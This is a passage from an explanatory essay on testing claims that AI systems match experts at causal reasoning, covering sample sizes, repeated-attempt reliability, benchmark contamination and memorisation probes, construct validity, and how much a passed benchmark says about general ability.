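either way, where 2.26 is the multiplier for a sample of ten. This assumes that the ten are a random sample of the experts named in the claim and that scores follow roughly a bell curve. Their 630 answers are then worth only about 200 independent ones. Even if the tester knew the system's score exactly, an equally good system would pass with a 5-point margin only slightly more than half of the time. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 18 experts. Giving the original ten more questions would help less, because it reduces the luck in each person's score but not the real differences between people.

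If a benchmark claim is only about ten named experts, the tester doesn't have to estimate how other experts would have done. But the developer can then say only that the system matched those ten, not that it matches epidemiologists in general.

Pairing by item can reduce the number of questions needed. The system and an expert answer the same questions, and the tester analyses the difference between them on each one. If some questions are hard for both sides, their difficulty largely cancels out. Suppose both sides are right on 77.5% of questions, both are wrong on 7.5%, and each side alone is right on another 7.5%. Each has an accuracy of 85%, but they differ on only 15% of the questions, rather than the 25.5% expected if their errors were unrelated. The required number of questions falls in proportion, from 631 to 371.

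The saving from pairing depends on people and machines finding the same questions hard. If their errors are unrelated, pairing saves nothing, and the tester will not know whether they are related until the results are in. Pairing also does not reduce the differences between experts. It is still worth doing because it guarantees that neither side gets easier questions than the other. That imbalance was the most obvious fault in the SuperGLUE comparisons.

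### Right once or right every time

Two systems that both score 90% on a single run can differ in how reliably they answer the same question on repeated attempts. If one system has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly and its attempts are independent, it answers a question correctly four times in a row with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. If the other always answers nine questions out of ten correctly and always fails the tenth, it gets four out of four on 90% of the questions.

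A user can reduce random errors by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. If each of three independent attempts has a 90% chance of being right, the majority is right about 97% of the time. Repetition doesn't help when the system adjusts for the wrong variable every time, but a user who knows about this weakness can avoid using the system for problems that expose it.

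*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November, measures this kind of reliability on elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to get every version in a family right on all four attempts, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest model scored less than 20%.

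These results suggest that the leading models' errors cluster on certain prompts. Passing a family requires sixteen correct answers. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, all sixteen would be right only about 61% of the time, but the actual figure is 85.8%. Vision prompts account for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less on them than on text.

The exam also has a selection effect that makes scores lower than they would be on elementary questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. With twenty attempts in all, a prompt that models get right 95% of the time would still be kept about 64% of the time. New questions will have the same bias, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to submit everyday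 questions that current models still get wrong.

Only two of the 136 families concern causal reasoning, so the exam hardly measures reliability in that area. But its design would suit a test of causal reasoning. A family might contain the kidney stone table, the same table with fragment size instead of stone size, a version in a different field, and one in which nobody recorded the size. A solver would have to answer all four correctly to get credit for the family.

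Experts should face the same requirement, because they also make slips. A tester cannot ask them the same question four times, since they would remember their first answer. The tester can instead give them the related versions over several sessions, mixed with other questions. For the comparison, the system should then get one attempt at each version, and the tester can report the system's repeated runs separately.

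## Contamination and how to control it

Contamination is a system's exposure, before or during a test, to the test's items, answers or close variants. It can give the system an advantage over human experts even when both take the same test under otherwise fair conditions. Language models learn from a large part of the public internet, so any benchmark published online may be in their training data.

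### Five ways to know the answer already

There are at least five ways to answer a causal question correctly without working it out, and people can use all of them too.

| Source of the answer | Causal example | Does it apply to experts? |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself | The training data contained the kidney stone table and its answer. | Yes, if they met the example in a course |
| A paraphrase | The training data contained the same figures in a story about two advertising campaigns. | Yes, in the same way |
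| Practice with the template | The developer trained the system on thousands of smoking, tar and cancer questions with different numbers. | Yes, but with dozens of exercises, not thousands |
| A well-known fact | The question is whether altitude affects temperature or the reverse. | Yes, and it is part of their expertise |
| A search during the test | An agent designing a study of a tax cut finds the published paper that the answer key came from. | Yes, if they have internet access |

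Knowing a well-known fact is not contamination by the definition above, because the fact isn't part of the test, but it can still make a question useless. A tester can identify legitimate knowledge by asking whether it would help with other real problems. An epidemiologist who knows that surgeons tend to spare frail patients certain operations can use this with any hospital's records, whereas a system that remembers "treatment A, by 83% to 78%" can use it only on that item. Remembered items and answers found online therefore spoil the test for people as well as for machines.

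Whether knowing a fact beforehand spoils a question depends on the skill the question is meant to test. Choosing assumptions requires knowledge of the field, so a question that tests this skill should allow the solver to use such knowledge. But if a question tests whether the solver can draw a causal conclusion from data, already knowing the conclusion spoils it, because the solver can answer without using the data.

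Practice with the template is harder to judge, because experts train for their work too. It undermines the general claim, which concerns new problems "without special preparation". A benchmark claim can still be true if the system has practiced, but the developer should disclose the practice.

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* that a model that only remembers familiar relationships could still save a scientist time, because most scientific studies combine familiar variables with new ones.

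### Signs that models remember benchmarks

The best-known search for memorised causal items concerns the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a set of 108 pairs of variables with measurements. The solver must identify which variable in each pair causes the other. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reproduced the high scores that Emre Kıcıman and co-authors had reported: 80% for GPT-3, 89% for GPT-3.5 and 96% for GPT-4.

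Kıcıman and co-authors also gave models the start of a row from the dataset, with its number and variable names, and asked them to complete it. According to the survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), GPT-3.5 reproduced 58% of the missing cells and 19% of entire rows, while GPT-4 reproduced 61% and 25%. The models may have guessed some cells, but reproducing so many complete rows is strong evidence that they had seen the dataset.

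The probe can't show how much memorization helped the models. GPT-4 got nearly all the causal directions right but could recite only a quarter of the rows. For the other pairs, it may have memorized the answer without the rest of the row, or learned the fact from another source. The answer key may also contain errors. Zečević and colleagues point out that the dataset's creators "do not guarantee that all provided ground truths are correct".

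Srivastava and colleagues ran similar probes on six causal graphs from BNLearn, a repository that researchers have used for decades. Given only a graph's name, GPT-4 listed every variable correctly for three of the six, which it is very unlikely to have done by reasoning. For four graphs from studies published after 2021, it listed none of the variables.

A second probe gave GPT-4 the name and all the variables, and GPT-4 had to supply the arrows. It drew three of the old graphs perfectly and got no arrows right on the new ones. This result is harder to interpret. Common knowledge may be enough to draw the arrows in a small graph about smoking and cancer. And in a separate experiment on one of the new graphs, about Alzheimer's disease, a method that queried a language model about the variables had an F1 score of 0.56 out of 1 (Corr2Cause also reports F1). The zeros in the probe therefore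 can't mean that such models have no information about the subject. GPT-4 may just have refused to reproduce a graph that it didn't recognise.

The same method scored 0.93 on Asia, a BNLearn graph of similar size. Memorization probably explains part of the difference, but the Alzheimer's graph is also harder. The five experts who built it disagreed substantially, and the final version kept any arrow that at least two of them had drawn.

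### Old questions and fresh ones

Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do worse on fresh material. They downloaded BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024, after the training cutoffs of all four models they tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote causal questions about the articles to form CausalProbe-2024, which the researchers compared with three earlier benchmarks.

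| Benchmark and its material | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, from before 2011 | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE, from before 2020 | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet, written by ChatGPT | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe, easy version | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
| CausalProbe, hard version | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

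Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to the freshness of the material and conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge from their training data. The table doesn't establish this, because the benchmarks also differ in difficulty. The two versions of CausalProbe come from the same articles, yet every model scored 5 to 7 points lower on the hard one. COPA and e-CARE are both old, but Claude 3 Opus scored 13 points lower on e-CARE. Three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on e-CARE, although CausalNet is newer.

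In a better experiment, researchers would write questions about old and new articles by the same procedure and give both sets to the model and to people who have read none of the articles. Suppose the model's score falls from 90% on the old questions to 75% on the new ones, while the people's score falls from 88% to 84%. The new questions are then about 4 points harder, and the model's remaining 11-point drop is better evidence of recall. This is the same reasoning as in the tax-cut study, with people as the comparison group.

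### Changing the letters

The Corr2Cause puzzles use letters for their variables. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models on about 206,000 of these puzzles and tested them on 1,162 others. They then tested the models on puzzles with a reworded hypothesis, and on puzzles with the alphabet reversed, so that A became Z and B became Y. Neither change affects the correct answer.

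The best model, a version of RoBERTa-Large, had an F1 score of 94.7 out of 100 on the original puzzles, 55.5 after rewording and 67.9 after the change of letters. Changing the letters lowered GPT2-Large's score the most, from 94.3 to 32.0. Random guessing scores about 20.

The second fall may be due to how Jin and colleagues generated the puzzles. They allowed arrows only from earlier variables to later ones. If they also lettered the variables in that order, A could cause B but B could never cause A. A model could then rule out many hypotheses from the letters alone, and this shortcut would cause errors when the alphabet was reversed. In that case, the models would have learned a pattern in the puzzle template rather than the answers to particular items.

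Some models may also have learned specific items, because some test puzzles may have been in the training set. The first version of the dataset contained duplicates, since "A is a parent of B" and "B is a child of A" produce the same sentence. Jin and colleagues later removed the duplicates but kept the original results, which they say roughly hold.

### What is known about newer models

We found no study that repeats the Tübingen probe, the CausalProbe comparison or the Corr2Cause renaming test on a model from 2025 or 2026. Roy and Parbhoo cite the renaming result but do not retest it. Their extension of Corr2Cause goes up to 24 variables, but every correct answer in it is "no", so a system that always answers "no" gets a perfect score.

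Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025), in *Structured Thinking Matters*, gave the original Corr2Cause puzzles to Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. It scored 32.7 when it answered directly and 48.3 when it first drew a graph of the stated correlations. These low scores suggest that Qwen3 had not memorised many of the answers, even though the puzzles had been public for about two years.

Renaming tests on CLadder provide the closest recent evidence. GPT-4 lost 5.3 points on versions with nonsense words, slightly less than the larger models in Yu and Zhou (2026) lost with placeholders. These losses are much smaller than those on Corr2Cause, probably because nobody had trained these models specifically on the puzzles. But a loss of this size would exceed a 5-point non-inferiority margin.

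Contamination affects newer models on other tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems widely used to compare coding systems. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that reject correct solutions.

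Faulty items can help reveal contamination. If those 82 checks accept only the official solution, a programmer who had never seen it would have little chance of passing them, and would probably score no higher than 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A higher score would suggest recall. Someone testing a causal benchmark could likewise look for items whose official answer is wrong and see how often the system gives that answer. Arbitrary mistakes, such as a misprinted number, are the most informative, because a system could repeat a common misconception without having seen the official answer.

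### Remedies and their weaknesses

**Private questions** are the simplest protection. The tester writes the questions, keeps them offline, and releases only a few examples to show the format. But the tester has to send the questions to the model during the test, usually on the developer's own computers, so the developer must agree not to store them, and the tester should retire them after a few uses. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the answer key, so independent experts should check the questions under a confidentiality agreement.

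**Items written after the training cutoff** protect against recall of the exact text. Srivastava and colleagues look for a recent study that contains a causal graph, then obtain the study's data or generate artificial data from the graph. They recommend repeating this with each year's papers. But the tester has to trust the developer's stated cutoff date, and a new paper may report much older facts. Chi and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with news, since a model that has never read about an event may have read about one like it. The expert baseline also has to exclude anyone who wrote or read the source paper.

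Fresh items also become less useful as later models train on them, although perhaps slowly. GPT-4 Turbo, which came out after the four new graphs, scored about the same on them as earlier models. Srivastava and colleagues think the graphs appear too rarely online for a model to memorise.

**Generated worlds** can supply new items for every test. In *CausalDS*, a program draws a causal model at random, produces data from it, adds a story and computes the answers. Because some of the stories include real causal pairs, Leban and colleagues swapped the stories and variable names but kept the rest of the task, and they report that the results were stable.

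A developer can still train a model on questions from a generator, especially a public one, and the small model's gains in *CauSim* suggest that this raises scores. The tester can keep some causal structures and question formats unpublished, then compare scores on the published and unpublished kinds. A much higher score on the published kinds would indicate such training, provided that experts find both kinds equally hard.

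**Randomly assigned causal roles** prevent an AI system from relying on known facts. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, use them in a benchmark where an agent runs experiments to repair a failing system, such as a greenhouse. The controls have realistic names, units and ranges, but the ones that matter are chosen at random. A correct repair is therefore good evidence that the agent learned something from its experiments.

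Experts can't rely on their field knowledge in such a world. An agronomist who starts with the control that matters most in real greenhouses has no advantage over a novice, and may waste some of her experiments. An AI system that matches agronomists on this test matches them at investigating an unfamiliar world, which is only part of their job. Chen and colleagues suggest building worlds where field knowledge narrows the search without revealing the answer. This would be a fairer test of claims about experts.

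**Filtering out items that a model can solve without the context** removes questions that require no reasoning about the evidence. METER did this with its passages. The tester hides the passage or data, asks the question, and drops the item if the model answers correctly. With four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, so a single attempt would discard many sound items. Requiring three correct answers out of three would discard only about 1.6% of sound items (0.25³), if the guesses are independent.

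Even then, the filter removes only the items that one particular model can answer without the evidence, and a later model may be able to answer more. Filtering also lowers that model's score relative to people's, as with Humanity's Last Exam. A tester can avoid this by keeping all the items and reporting how well each system does without the evidence. In ACED's set of direct causal questions and decisions, models given no data scored between 38% and 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the 58%, and reached 79% to 90% when it could collect data, so some of its success evidently didn't depend on the evidence.

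**Searches for traces of memorisation** can show that a model has seen an item, but not that it hasn't. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) describes a search that compares a model's output with the original text. The search found strong evidence that GPT-4 had seen SQuAD 2.0, a popular reading test, but none that it had seen the US medical licensing exam. The paper stresses that GPT-4 might still have seen the exam.

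A more recent search for memorisation has the same limitation. *DMCD* (2026) presents a system in which a language model proposes a causal graph from descriptions of the variables. Its developers asked the model to complete sentences from the benchmark papers and to identify each paper from its variables. For one dataset, they also gave the variables neutral names and reworded the descriptions. They found no evidence of memorisation, but the reworded descriptions kept their meaning, so the model could still have used known facts about the subject.

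Some searches for contamination are also easy to misread. Chi and colleagues used one that measures the words to which a model assigns the lowest probabilities, assuming that unfamiliar text contains more surprising words. By one version of this measure, Llama 3's average surprise was 12.2 on COPA and 7.3 on the easy CausalProbe questions. By the method's own assumption, the lower number suggests that the CausalProbe questions were more familiar, but Chi and colleagues took it as a sign that they were new. Llama 3 can't have been trained on the 2024 articles, so the measure probably reflects differences in style, such as GPT-3.5's predictable prose.

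None of these remedies stops an agent from looking up a published answer during the test. *CausalDS* disables network access, which also removes reference works that an analyst would normally use. The tester can instead give the AI system and the human experts the same offline library, or allow searches and inspect the logs.

### One item in three versions

When variables have everyday names, it's hard to tell whether a model reasoned from the evidence or used common knowledge, as *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024) notes. A tester can separate the two by varying the names and the evidence independently. Here is an invented item:

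Engineers release smoke in a warehouse on 100 randomly chosen days, and the alarm sounds on 95 of them. On 100 days when they release no smoke, it sounds on 2. They also set off the alarm by hand on 100 randomly chosen days, and smoke appears on 2 of them. On 100 days when they leave the alarm alone, smoke also appears on 2. Does smoke cause the alarm to sound, or does the alarm cause smoke?

- With familiar names, the answer is that smoke causes the alarm, and most people would say so without reading the figures.
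- With invented names, "florm" replaces smoke and "tavick" replaces the alarm. The figures stay the same, so florm causes tavick.
- With the direction reversed, the names are smoke and alarm again, but the results of the two experiments change places. Now the alarm causes smoke. This can really happen, because some security systems fill a room with fog when the alarm goes off.

Suppose the tester writes 100 such items, each in all three versions, and guessing would get half right. Different ways of solving the items would produce different patterns of scores.

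| Familiar | Invented | Reversed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | The solver uses the figures, though it may have practised this type of item. |
| 95% | 50% | 5% | It answers from the names and ignores the figures. |
| 95% | 93% | 60% | It can use the figures but often prefers the familiar fact when the two conflict. |
| 95% | 65% | 93% | Strange words confuse it, but it doesn't depend on familiar facts. |
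| 60% | 60% | 60% | It is poor at the task whatever the names are. |

The reversed version matters most, because a score well below 50% on it is very hard to explain unless the solver relied on the names. A low score with invented names alone could mean either that the solver needed the familiar facts or that it found the text confusing.

The scores can also give a rough estimate of how often a solver relies on names. Let r be the share of items it answers from the names alone, and suppose it reads the figures correctly on the rest. It then scores 100% with familiar names, 1 − r/2 with invented names (where it has to guess on a share r of the items) and 1 − r with the direction reversed. If r is 40%, the three scores are 100%, 80% and 60%. A score with invented names well below the midpoint of the other two suggests that the strange words themselves make the items harder.

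Experts should also take all three versions, with each expert seeing only one version of any item. The evidence in the reversed version has to be strong, or the test will penalise good judgment. Suppose an engineer thinks it 99 times as likely that smoke causes the alarm as that the alarm causes smoke, and the figures favour the second direction by a factor of 10. She should still favour the first by about 10 to 1, but her answer would be marked wrong. The figures in this item are far stronger and should persuade her. When the evidence is weak and the question is which assumptions to make, the tester should keep the real names and direction, because the test is then partly meant to measure the engineer's knowledge of alarms.

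## What one passed benchmark shows about a general capability

Suppose that a system passes a causal benchmark on fresh questions, in a fair comparison with well-qualified experts. That establishes the benchmark claim. To get from there to the general claim, about new causal problems in any field, a developer needs four premises:

1. The score is sound, and does not come from leaked questions, a faulty answer key or luck.
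2. The test samples causal reasoning, not some other skill that also produces right answers.
3. Success on this test goes with success on other causal tasks.
4. That link holds for AI systems as it does for people.

A developer can establish the first premise by using private questions, a checked answer key and a large enough sample. The other three premises concern what a sound score means, and running the same test more carefully can't settle them.

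### Whether the test samples causal reasoning

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they could not observe directly, such as personality.

A test can lack construct validity even if every answer in its key is right. In a typical item from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense proposed in 2011, a tree has crashed through a roof and the owner must get "it" removed or, in a second version, repaired. The solver has to decide whether "it" is the tree or the roof. But people write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees, so a model can answer by choosing the more common pairing of words. Ananya, in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, describes an experiment in which Yanai Elazar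 and colleagues turned the sentences into nonsense that no person could be expected to solve. The model RoBERTa still got at least 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

Many benchmark developers offer no evidence that their tests avoid such faults. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability being measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

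These percentages are rough. Two reviewers each read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it ends before CausalPitfalls, InterveneBench and ACED appeared.

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when people cite it as a test of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension. By the same standard, CLadder may be a valid test of calculating effects from a supplied causal graph, but not of causal reasoning as a whole.

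The choice of questions can narrow a test in less obvious ways. Bean and colleagues note that exams taken without a calculator use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how it handles larger numbers. Textbook causal problems have a similar bias, because their tables usually include the important common cause, which may be missing from hospital records.

Researchers can also use the scores to check construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two standard criteria. Convergent validity means that scores on different tests of the same ability correlate. Discriminant validity means that those scores correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on tests of other abilities. If models' scores on CausalPitfalls correlated as strongly with their scores on a programming test as with their scores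 on CLadder, CausalPitfalls might only be measuring how good a model is overall.

### Whether success carries over

Two benchmarks said to test the same ability can give opposite results. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with other models from the same series. It tests theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe and want. The reasoning models had a clear advantage on one benchmark, ToMBench, but did worse in every pairing on another, ToMATO. A developer could have reported either progress or decline by choosing which of the two results to publish.

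Models also rank differently on different causal tests. In the ACED benchmark by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra ranked first of 12 models at repairing failing systems but 13th of 17 at answering direct causal questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third on the questions but repaired almost nothing. Rankings in CausalDS also change depending on the skill tested.

A system can even fail to carry a skill over to larger problems of the same kind. Ananya reports that Nouha Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on almost all multiplication problems up to four digits by two. It was nearly perfect on the kind it had practised but did poorly on unfamiliar ones, although a person would use the same method for both. When the researchers checked models' working, they found that some right answers followed wrong calculations. GPT-3 is a 2020 model and current ones multiply far better, but the experiment is a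 good template for a causal test. A tester could compare a system's performance on problems with five variables and problems with 15, and check its working as well as its answers.

According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a high score can be treated as a sign of broader ability only if the model did not train on the benchmark's data and has learned the concepts that the benchmark is about. A developer who thinks both conditions hold can test that belief by predicting the system's scores on several causal tasks that look nothing like the first, before running any of them. If the predictions fail, the first score doesn't carry over to those tasks.

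### Exams that work for people

People routinely infer a broad ability from a short exam. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is reasonable for people and why it may fail for language models. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. For example, someone who believes that the second line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so an examiner can detect the misunderstanding with a few questions.

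"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines a keystone as a minimal set of questions that only a person who understands a concept correctly would answer correctly. Formally, let F be the set of ways in which people interpret the concept, including the correct one, f*. A set of questions S is a keystone if f* is the only interpretation in F that gives the correct answer to every question in S. Because F contains only human interpretations, a model that interprets the concept in a way no person does can answer every question in S correctly and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls this potemkin understanding.

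Suppose people follow one of three rules when they read the kidney stone table: never adjust, always adjust, or adjust only for variables that confound the comparison and that the treatment does not affect. People who never adjust get the original case wrong, and people who always adjust get the version with kidney fragments wrong. A person who answers both correctly must therefore be following the third rule. But a model might follow a fourth rule, such as "adjust if the column is called 'size', but not if it is called 'fragments'". It would pass both questions but fail if a hospital recorded the fragments in a column called "size".

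Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, and did much worse:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 27% |
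| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because the researchers doubled the error rate on yes/no questions, so that 1 would mean guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then, when asked, acknowledged that the word did not rhyme.

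The experiment is weaker than the argument, because the researchers didn't give the same tasks to people. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. Yet many students can define confounding and then fail to spot it in a study, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in people. Anticipating this objection, Mancoridis and colleagues simulated longer exams that also required several correct classifications, and models that passed these did only modestly better afterwards. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Someone who is right 90% of the time would do that in only about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates may be a poor guide to current systems.

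The argument holds whatever those rates are, as long as models sometimes make mistakes that people don't. For example, the models that Jin and colleagues trained on Corr2Cause, a causal benchmark, lost many points when the variables were renamed from A to Z and from B to Y, a change that would hardly affect a student's answers. A developer therefore can't assume that a pass mark that works for epidemiologists also works for a model.

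An evaluator can borrow the design of an existing experiment and ask both the system and a group of experts to first define confounding, then identify which of several studies are confounded, invent a confounded study, and change a study's design to remove the confounding. If experts who define confounding well also do well on the other tasks, but the system defines it well and does poorly on them, a good definition is valid evidence of understanding only for the experts.

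### How much a pass should change the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence a pass provides. Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 100 have expert causal reasoning in general and 900 do not. Before any test, the chance that a randomly chosen system has the ability is 10%. Suppose that a system with the ability passes a benchmark 95% of the time and a system without it passes 50% of the time. Then 95 of the 100 pass, and so do 450 of the 900. The chance that a system which has passed has the ability is

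95 / (95 + 450) ≈ 17%

The numbers are invented, but in general a pass is weak evidence of an ability if many systems without it would also pass. The table gives the results for other cases, all starting from 10%.

| Result | Probability with the ability | Probability without it | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 95% | 50% | 17% |
| Five independent passes | 77% | 3% | 73% |
| Five passes, four of which only repeat the first | 95% | 50% | 17% |
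| One pass on a stricter test | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| One failure on the original test | 5% | 50% | 1% |

Tests are independent if a system that lacks the ability is no more likely to pass the next test after passing one. Five sets of CLadder questions that differ only in their numbers would not be independent, because the same well-practised calculation solves them all. Most collections of benchmarks are partly independent. If a system that lacks the ability has an 80% chance of passing each of the other four tests once it has passed one, five passes raise the estimate to only about 30%.

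One pass on the stricter test is nearly as strong evidence of the ability as five independent passes on the original. To make a test stricter in this sense, the tester has to find and block each way a system could pass without the ability. The contamination controls address recall, practice and answers taken from the names. Requiring several skills in one task catches a system that has only one of them. Raising the pass mark alone is less effective, because a system that has memorised the answers will clear any mark, while some systems with the ability will start to fail.

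The tester can partly measure the false-pass rate by running the test on systems that nobody credits with expert causal reasoning, such as small models trained only for that benchmark. After such training, RoBERTa-Large would have passed Corr2Cause even with a pass mark of 90, but it would have failed if the test had included the puzzles with changed letters. If 59 such systems all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the false-pass rate is below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05), provided that the 59 are a fair sample of the ways a system can lack the ability. Such a sample is hard to get because many models share training data and methods.

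For human candidates, the rate may be close to 5%, because people misunderstand causes in a few predictable ways. Identical answers on the exam could therefore be strong evidence about a person but weak evidence about a model.

A failure on the original test lowers the estimate from 10% to about 1%, because only 5 of the 100 systems with the ability fail, along with 450 of the others. A failure divides the odds by ten, while a pass doesn't quite double them. Failure is more informative here because it is rare among systems with the ability, while passing is common in both groups. This holds only when systems with the ability are likely to pass. Most systems that are exactly as good as the experts would fail a non-inferiority test with only 50 answers per side, so failing it is little evidence that a system lacks the ability.

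### The case for generalising

More than a century of psychological research supports inferring a general ability from test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. David Krakauer reviews the later research in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. A single common factor, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation between people. It also predicts success at school and at work, and different sets of tests yield almost the same factor.

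Scores on different tests correlate more strongly among language models than among people. Krakauer collected published scores for models released from 2019 to 2025. All 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.82. On five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models. Part of this reflects newer models being better at everything, but the factor still accounted for 77% after he removed the trend over time. He also cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which the figure was about 66%.

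On this evidence, a model that does exceptionally well on one hard benchmark will probably do well on others, including causal ones nobody has tried yet. Someone who insists on testing every task separately is ignoring a pattern that has held across very different tests.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary that *Nature* published in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the conclusion of the four academics, two of them philosophers, that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they looked for success at increasingly demanding levels, as people do when judging one another, rather than for a single decisive test. The first level includes literacy and ordinary conversation.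 The second requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. The four academics concluded that leading models had already reached the first two levels.

Together, the results are stronger evidence of a general ability than any one of them is alone. A critic can attribute one olympiad medal to practice and one science exam result to leaked questions, but a general ability starts to look like the simpler explanation when dozens of results would each need a different one. In the Bayesian example, ten independent passes on the lenient test would raise the estimate from 10% to nearly 99%.

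Marcus and two co-authors reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that performance on individual, often well-known tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. That is true of each task, but it doesn't answer an argument based on all of them together. Vannacci (2026) also objects, in *AI and the human mind*, that statistical prediction of text is a known mechanism and enough to explain what a language model does, so there is no need to credit the model with intelligence. He would want evidence that this mechanism alone can't account for the model's behaviour, but no test could provide that, since every output of a program comes from its mechanism. His objection may bear on whether a model is intelligent, but the general claim is about how well it would perform.

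### What the correlations leave open

The correlations support generalising, but they also suggest that the passes aren't independent. Whether this matters depends on the common factor. If it is a general reasoning ability, it explains why the same models pass test after test, and the passes add up as evidence much as Chen, Belkin and colleagues suppose. If it is the amount of training data that resembles exams, many passes have the same explanation and provide little more evidence than one. Krakauer draws this distinction for human intelligence too, where psychologists still disagree about whether the common factor causes good scores or only summarises them.

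Correlation also reflects how the models rank against each other, not how they compare with experts. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on one causal test and 20, 30 and 40 on another. The scores correlate perfectly, but if experts average 75 on the first test and 85 on the second, the best model beats them by 5 points on the first and trails them by 45 on the second. And none of the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure tests causal reasoning.

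Krakauer sees signs that models are becoming more specialised, but his evidence is thin. On four of the benchmarks, the common factor's share was 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% among four later ones. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. The share can also fall because newer models all score near the maximum, where the remaining differences are mostly noise. When he removed the common factor from the five benchmarks, the remaining correlations were mostly negative and averaged −0.24. This is largely arithmetic, because the factor is close to a plain average of the five scores. What remains of each model's scores therefore has to sum to about zero, which makes the correlations average about −0.25 whatever the models can do.

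Other sources document uneven performance better, such as the ten ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes to make such profiles visible by using 18 scales for different kinds of ability and knowledge instead of a single comparison with "humans" or "experts". With each step up a scale, the share of people who can answer the questions falls by a constant factor. If that factor were ten, one person in 1,000 could answer questions at level 3. A developer who published such a profile would have to show the low levels along with the high ones.

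Defenders can reply that people are uneven too. An excellent epidemiologist may be hopeless at diagnosing a machine fault, and nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. This is a good defence of the conclusion in *Nature*, but not of the general claim about causal reasoning, because that claim compares the system with specialists in each field rather than with people outside it.

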